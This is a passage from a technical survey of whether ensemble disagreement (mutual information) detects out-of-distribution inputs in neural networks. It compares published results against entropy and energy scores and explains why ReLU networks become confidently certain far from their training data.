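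Kobayashi and colleagues then built ensembles with only one of the two sources. To remove the starting function, they subtracted it from each network's output. To remove the kernel's variation, they gave all members the same initial weights and then added a different random starting function to each. They trained on 1,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and used the variance of the outputs as the OOD score. The table gives the AUROC on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and scenes (LSUN):

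| What differs between members | MNIST vs clothing | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.971 | 0.516 | 0.789 |
| Starting function only | 0.978 | 0.509 | 0.758 |
| Kernel only | 0.937 | 0.562 | 0.691 |

No source of disagreement was best in every test. On house numbers, the ordinary ensemble did little better than chance, and the kernel alone did best. Data order seemed to matter little, since networks trained on small random batches behaved much like networks trained on all the data at once.

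Subtracting the starting function improved detection on most OOD sets in a larger and more realistic network, a WideResNet trained on all of CIFAR-10, though the threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.2). Kobayashi and colleagues do not claim that their theory's assumptions hold for this network. The theory assumes that weights barely move during training, while practical networks usually learn new features.

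### From different outputs to different probabilities

These results for wide networks concern raw outputs trained with squared error, whereas MI depends on class probabilities. The softmax function converts outputs into probabilities, and it can turn large differences between members' outputs into very small differences in probability. Suppose two members classify a picture as cat or dog. One scores "cat" 4.6 above "dog", and the other scores it 4.6 below. Their probabilities of "cat" are 0.99 and 0.01, and MI is 0.637 nats. If both members' scores for "cat" rise by 10, they exceed the scores for "dog" by 14.6 and 5.4. The members' scores are as far apart as before, but both probabilities of "cat" exceed 0.995 and MI is below 0.002 nats. Members that extrapolate very differently can therefore produce almost no MI if they all extrapolate towards the same class.

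## How well does mutual information detect novel inputs in experiments?

An ensemble can detect novel inputs well even if MI, which measures its disagreement, does not, because the same predictions also yield total entropy and average entropy, and either can serve as a detection score. To find out what disagreement contributes, researchers have to compare MI with the other two.

### Early tests scored total entropy

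Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested their ensembles on classes missing from the training data, and their main evidence was the entropy of the averaged prediction. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues compared several uncertainty methods on shifted data, and ensembles gave the least overconfident predictions, according to Abe, Buchanan and colleagues in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022).

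Both successes concern the averaged prediction, which can lose confidence either because the members disagree or because each member is uncertain. The early results therefore don't show whether disagreement itself detected novel inputs. In 2021, Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales reported that mutual information did worse than other scores on ImageNet-scale data, and in 2022 Xia and Bouganis devoted a paper to that comparison.

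### Five networks and nine kinds of unfamiliar image

Xia and Bouganis trained a deep ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks, a standard image classifier, on 200 of ImageNet's classes. The nine OOD sets ranged from mild to extreme:

- other ImageNet classes that resemble the 200
- everyday objects (Caltech-45) and general photographs (Openimage-O)
- plants and animals (iNaturalist)
- textures
- frames from colonoscopy videos and slides of colorectal cancer tissue
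- random noise
- ImageNet-O, a collection of images that a trained ResNet had confidently assigned to classes they do not belong to

Besides the entropy scores, they tried energy, which uses the raw scores zₖ before softmax:

E = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Energy is high when all the raw scores are low. In the dog-breed example, softmax gives the same probabilities for the scores (4, 0, 0) and (−6, −10, −10), but their energies are −4.04 and 5.96. Energy therefore keeps information that softmax discards about whether the picture fits any breed well.

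| Score | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR@95 | FPR@95 on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.860 | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| Energy of one network | 0.886 | 47.7% | 46.2% |
| Total entropy | 0.882 | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Average entropy | 0.881 | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| Mutual information | 0.835 | 78.8% | 90.1% |
| Energy averaged over members | 0.902 | 43.4% | 40.1% |

The means cover all nine OOD sets, and the one-network rows are averages over the five networks. MI comes last in every column. Disagreement among five networks detected OOD inputs less well than the entropy of a single network, which takes a fifth as much compute to train and run. Energy from one network also beat every entropy-based score of the full ensemble.

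On iNaturalist, MI had an AUROC of 0.820, but its FPR@95 was 90.1%, close to the 95% that random scores would give. This could happen if the ensemble members disagree strongly on a small share of in-distribution photographs, which would raise the threshold for FPR@95 but barely affect AUROC.

No score detected the ImageNet classes that resemble the training classes well. Every score had an FPR@95 between 80% and 84% on them, and averaged energy had a slightly lower AUROC than MI (0.776 against 0.779). The choice of score mattered much more on images that looked less like the training data.

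### Hesitant members cannot disagree strongly

Xia and Bouganis explain MI's failure by the success of average entropy. Unfamiliar images tended to make each network hesitate, and members that hesitate are never far apart. (One sentence of the paper describes average entropy as "much lower" on OOD data. This must be a slip, since the argument and the results both require it to be higher.)

Mutual information can be higher for a familiar input than for an unfamiliar one, as in this invented example with five ensemble members and four classes. For a familiar but slightly odd picture, four members give 95% to class A and 5% to class B, and the fifth gives 5% to A and 95% to B. For an unfamiliar picture, every member gives 40% to one class and 20% to each of the others. Two members give the 40% to A, and the other three give it to B, C and D respectively.

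| Picture | Average entropy | MI | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, one confident dissenter | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Unfamiliar, everyone hesitant | 1.33 | 0.05 | 1.38 |

The ensemble members' top predictions for the unfamiliar picture include four different classes, but its mutual information is less than a sixth of the familiar picture's. Average entropy and total entropy are both higher for the unfamiliar picture, as a measure used to detect novel inputs should be.

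MI added little to average entropy in Xia and Bouganis's experiments. They plotted the distribution of MI at each level of average entropy and found it much the same for ID and OOD images. MI also varied far less than average entropy did, so total entropy, the sum of the two, ranked images almost as average entropy alone would. Textures images were a partial exception. They had slightly higher MI than ID images with the same average entropy, and total entropy detected them better than average entropy did.

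### An ensemble as a panel of detectors

If disagreement is such a poor signal, something else must explain why ensembles detect OOD inputs better than single networks. Xia and Bouganis propose that each member is an imperfect OOD detector, and that averaging the members' scores cancels some of their errors because different networks are wrongly confident about different unfamiliar images.

To make this precise, they rescale each member's uncertainty score into a probability that the input is OOD. Jensen's inequality then guarantees that the averaged probability has a log loss no higher than the members' mean log loss:

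−ln[(1/M) Σₘ pₘ] ≤ −(1/M) Σₘ ln pₘ

where pₘ is the probability that member m's detector gives to the correct answer, "ID" or "OOD". Suppose two members give an OOD image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being OOD. Their log losses are 0.105 and 1.204, with a mean of 0.655. The averaged probability is 0.6, and its loss is only 0.511.

Averaging helps only if the members differ, because their detection errors are then spread over different images. A detector can benefit from this without measuring disagreement. If this explanation is right, averaging should also improve other scores, and it did. Averaging over five members lowered mean FPR@95 from 62.1% to 57.5% for entropy and from 47.7% to 43.4% for energy.

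The inequality is weaker than the experimental result. It applies to log loss, whereas AUROC and FPR@95 depend only on how scores rank inputs. It also compares the average with a typical member rather than with the best one, and it would hold even if no member could detect novel inputs.

### Does an ensemble add anything to a larger network?

Abe and colleagues found a similar result about disagreement under a different kind of shift. They trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with five members, and tested them on altered or newly collected pictures of the same classes. One test set, CINIC-10, has CIFAR-10's ten categories but takes its pictures from ImageNet. They measured a prediction's uncertainty as 1 − Σₖ pₖ², which is the sum of the variance among the members and their average uncertainty.

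Abe and colleagues found that ensemble variance was higher on shifted images than on in-distribution ones, as the usual argument predicts. When they compared only inputs with the same average uncertainty, the difference shrank to a few percentage points or was no longer statistically significant.

A hypothetical example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose variance is 0.02 on every easy picture and 0.20 on every hard one, whether or not the picture is shifted. If 10% of ID pictures and 50% of shifted pictures are hard, mean variance is 0.038 on ID pictures and 0.110 on shifted ones. Disagreement nearly triples, but only because more pictures are hard, which is already visible in the members' own uncertainty.

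Abe and colleagues then asked whether one larger network could replace the ensemble. They used the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Averaging the members' predictions improves on their mean score by exactly the variance among the predictions, so disagreement at an input measures the benefit of ensembling there. They compared an ensemble of small networks (ResNet-18) with one wider network that performed about as well overall. Both improved on a single small network for largely the same pictures, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on a newly collected version of it. With a different small network (VGG-11), the correlations were about 0.6.

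These correlations suggest that ensemble members disagree mostly where a small network lacks capacity. This fits the link Dern and colleagues derived between an ensemble's variance and the effect of enlarging a model. The evidence against MI as a novelty detector is less direct, because every test image belonged to a known class and the comparison did not score detectors by AUROC. A correlation of 0.6 also leaves much of the disagreement unexplained.

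### Comparisons that favour mutual information

Two more recent lines of work report that MI is the better signal. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) built a family of disagreement measures from the losses used to grade forecasts. Each measure is the expected extra loss from using the ensemble's averaged prediction when the true probabilities are those of a randomly picked member. Log loss gives MI, the Brier score gives the summed variance of the class probabilities, and zero-one loss, which only counts wrong answers, gives a measure that is zero whenever all members favour the same class.

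They trained five-member ensembles of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, repeated the experiment three times, and obtained these AUROCs:

| OOD data | MI | Brier version | Zero-one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

Mutual information was clearly better than the zero-one version, which ignores how confident the members are. It beat the Brier version by 0.01 or less, and on house numbers the difference was smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

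MI's lead over the Brier version was sometimes much larger when Hofman and colleagues used ImageNet as the ID data, with dropout and another approximation to the posterior in place of ensembles. With dropout and house numbers as the OOD data, MI scored 0.969 and the Brier version scored 0.580. One likely reason is that MI gives more weight than variance does to disagreement about unlikely classes, and hundreds of ImageNet's classes are unlikely for any picture.

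These tests support MI as a measure of disagreement, but they cannot show that disagreement is the best detection score because they did not include total or average entropy. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, report the same CIFAR-10 figures, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The later version adds the caveat that MI's lead may depend on the type of shift and the test set-up.

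MI's advantage over the related measures was also specific to OOD detection. In active learning, the zero-one version was better for choosing which examples to label. Hofman and colleagues prove that total uncertainty is the right score for deciding which predictions to withhold as probably wrong, if the ensemble's probabilities are accurate. Total uncertainty then equals the expected loss of the ensemble's averaged prediction, so withholding the predictions where it is highest leaves the lowest expected loss among the rest.

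*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) compares mutual information directly with entropy. Its method is meant to make ensembles of large pretrained networks less resource-intensive. It factors each weight matrix W into UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and the diagonal matrix Σ holds their strengths. All members share the directions, but each learns its own strengths and a few small extra parameters. The members start about 1% apart and diverge further during training.

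They fine-tuned four members on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data:

| Ensemble | Score | AUROC | FPR@95 | Mean on ID | Mean on OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Total entropy | 0.819 | 56.7% | 0.451 | 1.247 |
| Deep ensemble | MI | 0.825 | 57.0% | 0.110 | 0.354 |
| Singular value ensemble | Total entropy | 0.839 | 56.5% | 0.578 | 1.728 |
| Singular value ensemble | MI | 0.827 | 58.6% | 0.007 | 0.026 |

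Turkoglu and colleagues conclude that MI is the more informative score for OOD detection, partly because its mean rises by a larger factor from ID to OOD inputs. But their results are mixed. MI has a slightly higher AUROC than entropy for the deep ensemble and a lower one for the singular value ensemble, and its FPR@95 is worse for both. All these results come from a single run. The increase in the mean is also weak evidence about detection because it ignores how much the ID and OOD scores overlap. In the singular value ensemble, for example, MI rises by a larger factor, but entropy separates ID from OOD inputs better.

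The singular value ensemble's MI is about 1% of its total entropy, yet it ranks inputs nearly as well as the deep ensemble's MI, which suggests that small disagreements can carry a usable signal. A threshold chosen for one ensemble would not work for the other, because the deep ensemble's mean MI on familiar images is four times the singular value ensemble's mean MI on unfamiliar ones.

### Disagreement before softmax

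Another possibility is that disagreement is a good signal and softmax spoils it, since members with very different raw scores can still give almost the same probabilities. Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, measures the disagreement in the raw scores, which are also called logits. The procedure takes each member's raw score for the class the ensemble predicts, replaces negative values with a tiny positive number, and divides by the sum over members to get shares ηₘ. The disagreement score is then

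D = 1 / Σₘ ηₘ²

D equals M when all the scores are the same and approaches 1 when one member's score is much larger than the rest, so low values indicate an OOD input. If two members give the predicted class raw scores of 14.6 and 5.4, their shares of the total are 0.73 and 0.27 and D is 1.65, well below the maximum of 2.

Raina tested this on Bayesian neural networks, drawing 500 sets of weights from an approximate posterior instead of training separate networks. The table gives FPR@95 for four of the eight OOD sets:

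| ID data | OOD data | MI | Total entropy | Logit disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 28.6% | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| MNIST | Japanese characters | 15.0% | 15.6% | 11.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 33.6% | 21.6% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 50.7% | 44.4% |

Logit disagreement missed fewer OOD inputs than MI on all eight sets. Total entropy also beat MI on every set except the Japanese characters. Logit disagreement did better than total entropy on five sets and worse on three. Raina observes that MI's distribution had a longer tail, which hurts it at strict thresholds. A similar weakness would explain MI's poor FPR@95 on iNaturalist.

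It is less clear that disagreement produced the gain. D depends on the size of the raw scores as well as their spread. Scores of 10 and 8 give a D of 1.98, while scores of 3 and 1 give 1.60, although both pairs differ by 2. An unfamiliar image that lowers every member's score will therefore appear to cause disagreement. Energy also responds to low raw scores and needs only one network. Raina did not compare D with energy or the plain average of the raw scores, which would have separated the two effects. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Raina also multiplied the standard deviations of the last layer's weights by 100 at test time to make the samples vary more, so the result may depend on that setting.

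### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the comparison is clear. Hofman and colleagues found MI better than other measures of disagreement, while Xia and Bouganis found it worse than scores that include the members' own hesitation. Both can be true. The studies that compare MI with total entropy on the same predictions mostly favour entropy, by margins that vary a great deal:

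| Study | ID data | OOD data | AUROC of MI | AUROC of total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Bouganis | ImageNet-200 | Similar ImageNet classes | 0.779 | 0.797 |
| Xia and Bouganis | ImageNet-200 | iNaturalist | 0.820 | 0.911 |
| Turkoglu and colleagues, deep ensemble | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.825 | 0.819 |
| Raina | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.898 | 0.903 |
| Raina | MNIST | Japanese characters | 0.973 | 0.973 |
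| Raina | MNIST | Clothing | 0.958 | 0.988 |

The gaps are small where the OOD inputs resemble the training data. The two largest gaps, 0.03 for clothing and 0.09 for iNaturalist, occur on inputs that look quite different from the training data. The usual argument for MI implies the reverse, since members should be freest to disagree far from their data. A possible explanation is that very strange images make every member unsure, so average entropy detects them easily and MI has little room to rise.

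The number of classes may add to the effect. With 200 classes, average entropy can reach 5.30 nats, while the MI of five members cannot exceed 1.61. With ten classes, average entropy can reach only 2.30 and the MI limit stays the same, so average entropy has less of an advantage. The evidence is only suggestive, because the ImageNet and CIFAR experiments also differ in their networks, image sizes and OOD sets.

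Benchmarks with clear ID pictures also favour entropy, because high entropy is good evidence of novelty only if familiar inputs rarely produce it. Raina describes DirtyMNIST, a data set in which half the images are ordinary digits and half are generated digits that could be read in more than one way. A network's entropy cannot separate these digits from clothing well. In the worst case, every ambiguous digit scores above every piece of clothing and every ordinary digit scores below, which gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. MI should do better, because ensemble members that have learned that a digit is ambiguous all split their probability between the possible readings in the same way. Smith and Gal saw this pattern when they blended digits, though they did not test MI as an OOD detector on such data. DirtyMNIST was introduced alongside a different method, which uses the density of a network's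 internal features.

MI also has an advantage when the members are individually confident on OOD inputs. It was the best score on ImageNet-O, whose images were selected because a network had been confident about them, which handicaps any score based on the members' individual uncertainty. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members were individually more confident on these images and so could disagree strongly. Adversarial attacks on images of cats and dogs had a similar effect in Smith and Gal's experiments, where entropy did worse than chance and MI did somewhat better. In both cases, MI could help only because some members were confident in different classes. If they had all been confident in the same class, MI and both entropies would have been close to zero.

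## When do all members agree confidently far from the data?

Members agree confidently when they all give high probability to the same class, like the five networks that all classify a car as a cat. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. Simple geometry predicts that ReLU networks will agree confidently in most directions away from the data.

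### Why a single network grows certain

For any given input, a ReLU unit is either off or passes its value on unchanged. A network has finitely many units and so finitely many on/off patterns. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region, and inside that region each class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

zₖ(x) = vₖ·x + aₖ

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what this implies along a ray, which means for inputs αx as α grows. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and re-enter it, and there are only finitely many regions, so the ray eventually stays in one of them. From there on, the lead of class k over class j is

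zₖ(αx) − zⱼ(αx) = α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

The score of the class with the steepest slope increases relative to every other class's score at a constant rate. Since softmax depends only on the differences between scores, that class's probability tends to 1. The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and requires only that no two classes have identical slopes vₖ in the region. The exceptions are the rare directions where two classes tie for the steepest slope.

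Dividing all the scores by a constant is a common way to reduce a network's overconfidence, but the network still becomes overconfident farther from the data. In a two-class problem, a lead of 7 corresponds to 99.9% confidence. If the lead grows by 1 per unit of distance, the network reaches that confidence after 7 units. Dividing the scores by 10 moves that point to 70 units.

Hein and colleagues tested the prediction by multiplying images of random noise by larger and larger factors until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. The scaled images usually contained impossible pixel values, but when they forced those values back into the valid range, each network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

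### From one network to five

Hein's theorem concerns single networks. An ensemble could still detect these inputs if its members confidently predicted different classes, so detection depends on how often their slopes are largest for the same class.

Suppose five members classify inputs as A or B. All five score A and B equally at one point, and from there A's lead grows by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 per unit of distance, respectively.

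| Distance | Probability of A, lowest to highest | Variance of the leads | Total entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 to 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.583 | 0.0020 |
| 2.5 | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.278 | 0.0044 |
| 5 | 0.982 to 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.049 | 0.0018 |
| 10 | 0.9997 to 0.99999 | 2.00 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |

MI rises with distance at first, peaks at a distance of about 2.5 and then falls towards zero. If the training data lie at a distance of about 1, an input ten times as far away has about a thirtieth of their MI, so a detector would rank it as more familiar than the training data. Between the same two distances, the variance of the members' leads in raw score grows a hundredfold, but this growth is lost when softmax converts the scores to probabilities.

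If one member's slope instead has the opposite sign, that member's probability for B approaches 1 while the other four members' probabilities for A approach 1, and MI approaches 0.500 nats. Far out on any ray, each member's own entropy approaches 0, so MI approaches the entropy of the members' votes. With five members and two classes, the only possible limits are 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.500 nats for four to one and 0.673 nats for three to two.

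To see how common split votes are, suppose that each of five members separates two classes in a plane with a straight line through the origin, and that the lines are tilted by −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 degrees. Members vote differently only between the outermost lines, in two 20-degree wedges that cover 11% of all directions. In the remaining 89%, the vote is unanimous and MI tends to zero. The wedges become narrower as the training data fix the boundary more precisely.

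### One extreme feature

Members trained on the same data can also share an accidental slope. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) describe a problem with two features, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label depends only on the sign of x₁, so the best classifier ignores x₂. They ask whether a detector should flag the input (1, 1000). The answer depends on what x₂ represents, which cannot be determined from the training data. If x₂ is a medical measurement, such a value surely deserves attention, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the model is right to ignore it.

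In practice, a chance correlation in the sample would leave a small weight on x₂. Suppose the lead of the positive class is 3x₁ + 0.01x₂. Linear classifiers trained to convergence on the same noisy labels all reach the same solution, so every member has this weight. It has little effect on the training data, where x₂ rarely exceeds 3. For the input (−1, 1000), however, the lead is −3 + 10 = 7. Every member is 99.9% confident in the positive class, although x₁ points to the negative one, and MI is zero. Members of the earlier two-weight model disagreed about a feature that never varied in training, but here x₂ did vary, so the data gave every member the same slightly wrong weight.

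Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved in *Know Your Limits* that as a single feature grows without limit, the class variance, total entropy and mutual information of an ensemble of ReLU networks all converge to fixed values. The proof requires every class score of every member to keep changing with the feature in the outermost region. In one of their examples, about 6% of the plotted points violated this condition.

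Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such ensembles cannot detect OOD inputs reliably. The theorem alone does not prove this, because it shows only that MI becomes constant, which need not mean low. A constant 0.500 from a four-to-one vote would stand out clearly from the values on most familiar inputs. The theorem does rule out a score that keeps rising with distance, as a reliable detector's should.

### Evidence from two moons

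The best-known demonstrations use two moons, an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents in a plane, one for each class. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' plot, a deep ensemble is uncertain along the boundary between the classes and certain everywhere else, even far from the crescents. They trained the members without a penalty on large weights to encourage different solutions, but all the members still divided the plane with nearly the same diagonal line. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) shows the same pattern for three members.

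In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested an ensemble of ten members, each with 12 residual layers, on two moons and on two flat ovals of points that a straight line can separate. With the ovals, the ensemble was confident about a cluster of OOD points that it had not seen in training, while a Gaussian process was not. Their explanation is that an ordinary output layer bases its confidence on an input's distance from the decision boundary rather than its distance from the data.

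The first two plots show total entropy, and Liu and colleagues plotted how close the averaged probability is to 0.5, so none of them shows MI. They are still evidence about MI, because MI cannot exceed total entropy. But they do not show how inputs would rank by MI. A detector could still work if MI were even lower among the training points than far from them, and a colour scale that includes the uncertain boundary would hide such a small difference.

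Liu and colleagues' main comparison also favours the Gaussian process. They plotted the variance of the raw scores for the Gaussian process but used the averaged probability for the ensemble, explaining that ensembles have no convenient expression for the variance. In the example with five slopes, however, this variance is easy to compute, and it rises with distance while MI falls. When Liu and colleagues plotted the probability-based measure for every method, the decision boundary showed up more strongly.

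Ulmer and Cinà plotted MI on the same kind of data. For a dropout network and for an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ, MI was lowest around the training points, as it should be. An ordinary ensemble, which they scored by class variance, had large open regions of constant uncertainty. The anchored ensemble showed much less of this, which suggests that the failure depends on how similar the members are.

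Ensembles detect out-of-distribution inputs better in gaps between training points than beyond the outermost data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* describes five networks trained on one-dimensional data with no examples between −2 and 2. The members disagreed in this gap, and MI was high. Total entropy was high there too, but it was also high near −4 and 4, where the labels were ambiguous. No member has to change its answer beyond the outermost data, but if the labels on the two sides of a gap differ, every member has to place a boundary somewhere inside it, and the data do not determine where.

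### Models without softmax

Regression models predict numbers and have no softmax to compress the differences between ensemble members, so their disagreement should grow more reliably with distance from the training data. Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, tested this on a simulated pendulum. Ten ReLU networks estimated the acceleration of gravity, g, from the pendulum's mass, length, swing angle, and ten measurements of its period. The 90,000 training examples covered lengths from 0.2 to 0.8 metres and g from 5 to 15 m/s².

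The spread of the members' predictions rose as either quantity left its training range. Caldeira and Nord judged the increase large enough to help flag unfamiliar inputs, but too small to reflect the size of the errors. When the true g was above 15, every network predicted a value near, but never above, the top of the training range. The members therefore shared an error that grew with g, and their spread could not reveal it.

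A more severe case of the same problem appears in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), where ten networks predicted how a car's bumper beam deforms in a crash. Nine of them had almost the same test error, between 2.45% and 2.50%. On five simulations kept out of training, bands meant to contain the true deformation 95% of the time contained it only 42% of the time on average, and 5% in the worst simulation. In that simulation, the nine members agreed almost perfectly but shared the same bias. The five simulations were not necessarily far from the training data, so this result does not show that distance caused the confident error.

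*Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) describes the opposite behaviour in three generative models that differed only in their random initialisation. They gave consistent outputs for valid requests and disagreed on requests outside the valid range. The paper criticises this approach for the computing resources needed to run three models, not for the quality of the signal. Both results concern models without a softmax output, so neither tests the mechanism that makes classifiers agree.

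### Do real inputs lie on such rays?

Real inputs rarely resemble a training image multiplied by ten. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Their experiments with noise images show that a single network can still be falsely confident within that range, but these images are not natural photographs either.

On natural images, ensembles do much better than the plots of two moons would suggest. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* reports AUROCs for five-member ensembles with house numbers as the OOD data, averaged over 25 runs:

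| Network | CIFAR-10: MI | CIFAR-10: total entropy | CIFAR-100: MI | CIFAR-100: total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.941 | 0.948 | 0.842 | 0.834 |
| ResNet-110 | 0.947 | 0.951 | 0.851 | 0.837 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.884 | 0.883 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 0.972 | 0.977 | 0.770 | 0.795 |
| VGG-16 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.721 | 0.796 |

If the members confidently agreed on most house numbers, the AUROC of MI would be close to or below 0.5, but the lowest value is 0.721. Because these values are averages, the members may still confidently agree on a minority of images. The averages also don't show whether the members were confident or uncertain on the missed images.

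Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that ensemble members can fit the training set in more varied ways when the data are complex. In their test with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, scored by total entropy, AUROC rose from 0.906 for one network to 0.933 for five and 0.942 for fifteen. If five networks each assigned a meaningless image to one of ten classes at random, all five would agree on about one image in 10,000. Such variety may be why combining dropout networks removed some of the regions of false confidence that Smith and Gal found in a single network. To agree confidently, the members must all make the same mistake, which is more likely when, for example, an unseen class shares features with a known one.

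The reply is weaker for tables of measurements because their values often have no fixed limit. Entering a weight in grams instead of kilograms multiplies one feature by 1,000, the kind of change Ulmer and Cinà studied. They cite an earlier study of medical data in which uncertainty methods failed to detect clinically relevant groups of unfamiliar patients.

Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their proof extends to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that behaves the same way for large values. Most transformers, the networks behind language models, apply layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a fixed spread. When this step comes just before the final linear layer, the class scores cannot grow without limit, so Hein's theorem no longer guarantees that confidence approaches certainty as the input grows. Confidence can still settle at a high value.

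### Putting a limit on the confidence

Another reply is to treat some of the weights as uncertain. Ulmer and Cinà list this among the possible remedies and cite work by Kristiadi and colleagues from 2020. The simplest version replaces the weights of the last layer with a Gaussian distribution around their trained values. At distance r along a ray, class A's lead over B then has a mean of mr and a standard deviation of sr, ignoring constants. Each sampled set of weights still becomes certain as r grows, but some samples become certain of B. The averaged probability of A therefore approaches

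Φ(m/s)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This limit is below 1, and MI approaches the entropy of the corresponding split.

The protection this gives depends on the ratio m/s. With a ratio of 1, the averaged probability approaches 0.84 and MI approaches 0.44 nats. With a ratio of 2, the limits are 0.98 and 0.11 nats, and five samples would be unanimous about 89% of the time, so a small ensemble would usually show no disagreement. The five slopes in the earlier example have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.14, a ratio of about 7. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation would let the averaged probability come within about one part in a trillion of 1. The averaged probability returns to 0.5 only if the standard deviation grows faster than the mean.

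Hein and colleagues instead changed the training by adding noise images, altering each one to maximize the network's confidence, and training the network to assign every class equal probability. On scaled noise with valid pixel values, the share of predictions above 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and to zero for MNIST and CIFAR-100, but only to about 50% for house numbers. Without the limit on pixel values, the CIFAR-10 network still reached 99.9% confidence at a median scaling factor of 45, consistent with the theorem.

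Liu and colleagues replaced the output layer of a single network with an approximate Gaussian process and constrained the hidden layers to preserve distances between inputs. On the two moons dataset, this network was uncertain away from the data, where the ensemble was confident. Its advantage was much smaller on natural images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD data, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.990 for the network and 0.964 for a ten-member ensemble, where 1 is perfect detection.

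MI can be low far from the data even when every member is uncertain. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that the safest prediction for an input outside the training domain is an even split over the classes, because this minimises the worst possible expected loss. If every member predicted that split, MI would be zero. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel gives a slightly higher value. Suppose it models the difference between two classes' logits with a prior variance of 1. Far from the data, this difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The averaged prediction is then 50:50, but most of the sampled functions are only mildly confident, so MI is about 0.09 nats.

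## Why does measured disagreement shrink as models grow?

In most experiments, ensembles of large networks disagree less than ensembles of small ones, even though a network with more weights can fit the same training data in more ways. Epistemic uncertainty collapse is this fall in measured MI as networks or groups of networks grow while the training data become no more informative.

### Low disagreement where data are scarce

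Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and measured MI on ordinary test images. Above about a thousand training images, MI fell as they added data, as expected. Below that number, it rose as they added data. With so few images, MI was also about the same for correctly and wrongly classified test images, whereas ensembles trained on large subsets had clearly higher MI on their mistakes.

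Fellaji and Pennerath used fully connected networks with two hidden layers of varying width. On MNIST, MI fell as the layers widened, for any fixed amount of training data. On CIFAR-10, MI had a trough for large networks trained on few images, where they had expected it to be highest. They named this trough "the hole", and it also appeared in networks with dropout. Larger networks were at least as accurate as smaller ones, so overfitting does not explain it.

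The hole harmed detection. For large networks trained on little CIFAR-10 data, MI was lower on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 test images, and its AUROC dropped below 0.5. The same happened for small networks with plenty of data, and Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain why. Detection worked well for large networks trained on many images, which is the more common case in practice.

### Two principles and how binding they are

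Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, turned these expectations into two principles. The data principle is that epistemic uncertainty must not rise when the training set gains examples. The model principle is that it must not fall when the model gains parameters. Bayesian linear regression obeys both. With k uncorrelated features, n examples, a prior variance of σ₀² for each weight and a noise variance of σ², the epistemic variance is

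k / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²)

If both variances are 1 and there are 99 examples, this gives 0.1 for ten features and 0.2 for twenty.

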